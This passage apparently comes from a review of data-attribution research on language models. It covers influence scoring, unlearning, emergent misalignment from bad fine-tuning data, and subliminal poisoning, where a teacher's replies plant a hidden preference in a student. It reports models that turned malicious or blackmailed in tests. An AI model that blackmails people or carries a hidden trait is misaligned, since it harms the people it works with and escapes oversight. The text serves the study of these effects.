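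The toxicity filter used no gradients, yet it did better than removing documents by influence. Because the filter only deleted text, while the new method penalised it, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing tokens instead of documents and how much came from the penalty. Penalising tokens chosen by a classifier that needs little compute would help to separate the two. Matlin and colleagues similarly question whether the method would beat such classifiers once the compute used to calculate influence is included. Scoring the corpus with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one processor. Using Pythia-160M as a stand-in and some shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours, and Pythia's selections worked nearly as well for the larger models.

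### Regions of a corpus

Scores for individual documents can also be too noisy, in which case averaging them over groups of documents helps. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of the pretraining data support social reasoning in the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3. They sorted the documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million in all, or about 0.5 per cent of the deduplicated corpus, then scored the sample with TrackStar and averaged the scores within each group.

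If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error in their average is a hundredth of the error in one score. Averaging doesn't remove an error that a whole group shares, such as a bias towards short texts.

The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and the other three cover knowledge of social science, knowledge of science and technology, and scientific reasoning (ARC-Challenge). The group scores for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other test, while those for the other three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. The group that most favoured SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support, an odd category whose texts contain a lot of dialogue.

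This group scored below average for the other three tests. But when the researchers weighted the queries by whether the model answered correctly, its standardised score for ARC-Challenge went from −1.9 to +6.0, the highest of any group. The project page describes the second calculation as showing the same pattern as the first, which is true for SocialIQA but not for ARC-Challenge.

To test the rankings, the researchers used unlearning, which is further training that makes a finished model worse at predicting chosen text. For each topic, they had the model unlearn text from high-scoring groups and, separately, random text on the same topic. Three seeds per topic gave 72 pairs for each test. These are the median differences in the damage to accuracy:

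| Test | Extra damage from high-scoring text (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, the random control rules out the explanation that unlearning any text on the same topics would do as much damage. But the high-scoring text may have contained more dialogue, so format could still explain the difference. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the high-scoring text did slightly less damage than unlearning random text. Matlin and colleagues call the unlearning result "partial causal validation".

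Retraining without the text would give stronger evidence, but for 72 pairs it would mean pretraining 144 models. Unlearning shows how a finished model changes when training pushes it away from some text, not what the model would have become without that text. If twenty documents teach the same fact, leaving one out of pretraining would hardly matter, but unlearning that one could suppress the fact.

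Unlearning is also not fully independent of the search. In its simplest form, an unlearning step is a training step in reverse, so to first order it changes the query's loss by the gradient product used in TracIn, with the opposite sign. The search calculates much the same product, so unlearning a high-scoring document should worsen the model's performance on the matching test whether or not the model originally learned anything from it. The unlearning experiment is still informative because this prediction can fail, as it did for ARC-Challenge.

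In their paper on steering pretraining, Matlin and colleagues list two further problems with unlearning. Suppressed behaviour can come back when a model trains on separate facts, so unlearning may hide knowledge instead of removing it. It can also damage neighbouring knowledge. They recommend using unlearning only to screen candidates before retraining.

### Removing indirect evidence for grammar

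The models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* were small enough to retrain. The 60,000 sentences that the search ranked highest made up 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and most of them were not direct examples of the rule in question. The overlap in indirect evidence was twice as large for similar rules as for unrelated ones.

In the retraining test, removing the top indirect sentences did more damage than random removal. This measured their effect as a group directly, but only with the direct examples still in the training data. *Under the Influence* notes that the search also ran with those examples present. Misra and Mahowald found that related phrases matter less when a model can learn from direct examples, so the indirect sentences might have mattered more if the experimenters had removed both kinds.

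*Under the Influence* cites one experiment that gives evidence against the idea that models learn grammar indirectly. Researchers added made-up words to the training text, and the models learned how to use a word from direct examples such as "*w* loves herself", but not from indirect ones. Other experiments may have found otherwise because ordinary English has thousands of related sentences, whereas a made-up word has only the evidence that the researchers supply.

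### Searching for a trait instead of a reply

A query usually consists of particular replies, but a trait such as malice can appear in many different wordings. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this reply to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

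Kowal and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, replaced the loss on the reply with a measure of the trait inside the model. Let $a(x)$ be the model's internal activity at one layer when it processes text $x$, and $v$ a direction in which that activity moves when the text shows the trait. One way to find $v$ is to subtract the average activity on ordinary replies from the average activity on malicious ones. The influence formula works for any $f$ that varies smoothly with the weights, so they used

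$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta)$$

and left the rest of the formula unchanged. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait. For the revenge question, the top results included text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The paper also tests two shortcuts that need no gradients. Projection Difference measures how much further a training reply lies along $v$ than the model's own reply would. Vector Filter scores only the training reply. For 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference took 142, and the full method took 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian.

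The main test was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on datasets of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong mathematics. Half of the examples in each dataset were ordinary. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. A language model then rated the retrained model's replies for malice from 0 to 100.

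Removing the top examples lowered the rating in every setting, and the new method outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Training on the full insecure-code set gave a malice rating of about 1, while Kowal and colleagues report ratings of around 10 after training only on the examples the search selected. The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on the mathematics set Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

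They also tried real post-training data, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training on all of it raised the malice rating from 0.5 to 2.3 and the score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score but a malice rating of 0.8. Using less data also limits the increase in malice, so the effect of the selection has to be measured against training on a random 5 per cent, not on the full set.

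### Bad advice with random and text-based controls

Half of each set in Kowal and colleagues' main test was harmless, so a method could succeed just by separating good examples from bad ones, which a content classifier can often do without any information about the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by using only bad examples. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice, which made about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and fine-tuned again 12 times for each.

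| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

In the random control, having a fifth less data made almost no difference. The rows for WildGuard, the classifier of unsafe text, are a text-based control and show that the influence ranking captured something beyond the harmfulness that WildGuard detects. The text may still contain other clues, and Paulo and colleagues think a better measure of harmfulness is possible. They also checked the length of the examples and the model's loss on them, but neither predicted much.

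The ranking was informative throughout. In training runs that each used a tenth of the data, the most influential tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points less. But even low-ranked examples made the model misaligned. Influence also depended on the model. Rankings from one model helped filter data for another, but not as well as the second model's own rankings.

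Training on the least influential fifth of the examples also reduced bad behaviour within the subject of the advice, from about 95 to just under 80 per cent. Some examples may therefore cause more general misalignment partly because they teach the narrow task better, though they may also carry more of an "evil" character.

### Traits from innocent-looking documents

Filtering is hardest when the responsible documents don't show the trait. This happens when developers train a model on replies written by another model, the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on example replies but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This model showed negative emotion, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in the kind of test used on Claude. For both the date confusion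 and the blackmail, they found a small set of prompts that affected the trait. Replacing the teacher's replies to those prompts with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not.

Replacement and removal are two of the ways to test whether training data "caused" a behaviour, and here they give opposite answers. This may be because the teacher's remaining replies still carry the trait, while replies from a different teacher train against it. The result also shows that a model can learn to blackmail from its teacher's replies to prompts, without any new stories about hostile AI.

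In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for such documents in a setting where they knew the answer. As in the subliminal-learning experiments, a student picks up a preference from the filtered output of a teacher told to favour a target. Here the target is, for example, Ronald Reagan, and the output is answers to ordinary requests. For each of these poisoned replies, there is a clean reply to the same request from a teacher without the instruction.

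The following further details and results are second-hand, from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of the post. The targets were Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. There were 4,000 poisoned replies, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. A method called GradDiff, which was not given the targets, picked out themes such as British spelling and devotional language.

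The researchers also swapped replies for their twins and measured how often the student mentioned the target. They chose which replies to swap in four ways: at random, with a language model as judge, with MAGIC, and with a new method, SwapMagic. Without any swaps, a student trained on the poisoned data mentioned the target 63 per cent of the time.

| Choice of replies | 1% of poisoned replies swapped for clean ones | 50% of clean replies swapped for poisoned ones |
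|---|---|---|
| Random | 61% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

The random row shows that only about 2 of SwapMagic's 32 points came from adding clean text. In the last column, a randomly chosen half of the poison had no effect, while a well-chosen half had as much effect as all of it, so the effects are far from additive. To first order, the effect of a swap is the effect of adding the new reply minus the effect of the old one. A score for removing the old reply doesn't measure the effect of adding the new one, which may be why MAGIC did so poorly in that column.

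According to Barlark, Rosser and colleagues call the task unrealistically favourable and report negative preliminary results in more realistic settings. The methods were also slow and expensive to run.

There may be no meaningful feature to find in such data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned models on lists of truly random numbers, with no teacher and so no hidden trait to pass on. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming a particular favourite animal, such as elephants. When they trained a new model with numbers chosen by these estimates left out of the loss, its stated favourite changed. The best numbers to leave out varied between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with different seeds or data orders, so any theme found in them would be an accident of one training run.

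### Five questions about evidence

Attribution results can answer several different questions, which Matlin and colleagues separate as follows:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What an answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and counterfactual | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| Explanation: what might explain the contribution? | Patterns in the content, wording and structure of the top documents, weighed against rival explanations | Whether the model depends on the pattern that makes sense to a reader |
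| Prediction: does the relationship hold for new cases? | Predictions checked on evidence not used to make them | Whether predicting attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| Intervention: does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| Mechanism: how does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose in future |

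Researchers don't have to answer these questions in order. For example, Coalson and colleagues used their selected tokens to reduce toxicity without showing that the same pattern would identify harmful text in a new corpus.

An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason because it changes everything about the selected documents at once. Suppose a search for the sources of blackmail returns thrillers about murderous computers, and removing them lowers the blackmail rate from 60 to 40 per cent. The obvious explanation is the computers. Two controls can test it:

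- **Random removal** takes out the same amount of text, chosen by chance. If the rate stays near 60, the drop wasn't just an effect of training on less text.
- **Text-matched removal** takes out documents that share one feature with the top results but that the search did not select. If removing other stories about murderous computers leaves the rate at 59, while removing thrillers without computers lowers it to 42, the plot was probably responsible.

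Without the second control, the researchers might filter only stories about computers out of the next corpus and find that the blackmail remained.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four open models on bad data strengthened a few of their internal features, and that turning these features up or down changed the models' emergent misalignment. A search of a corpus standing in for the models' pretraining data traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model wrote from the same material did.

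This shows that villainous content alone wasn't enough in fine-tuning. The web pages may still have shaped the features during pretraining, because adding text to a finished model doesn't test what would have happened if that text had been removed at the start. The pages and the new examples differed in both format and author, so the cause could be the question-and-answer structure or the way language models write. Putting the human-written text into the same format, without rewording it, would help to distinguish these explanations.
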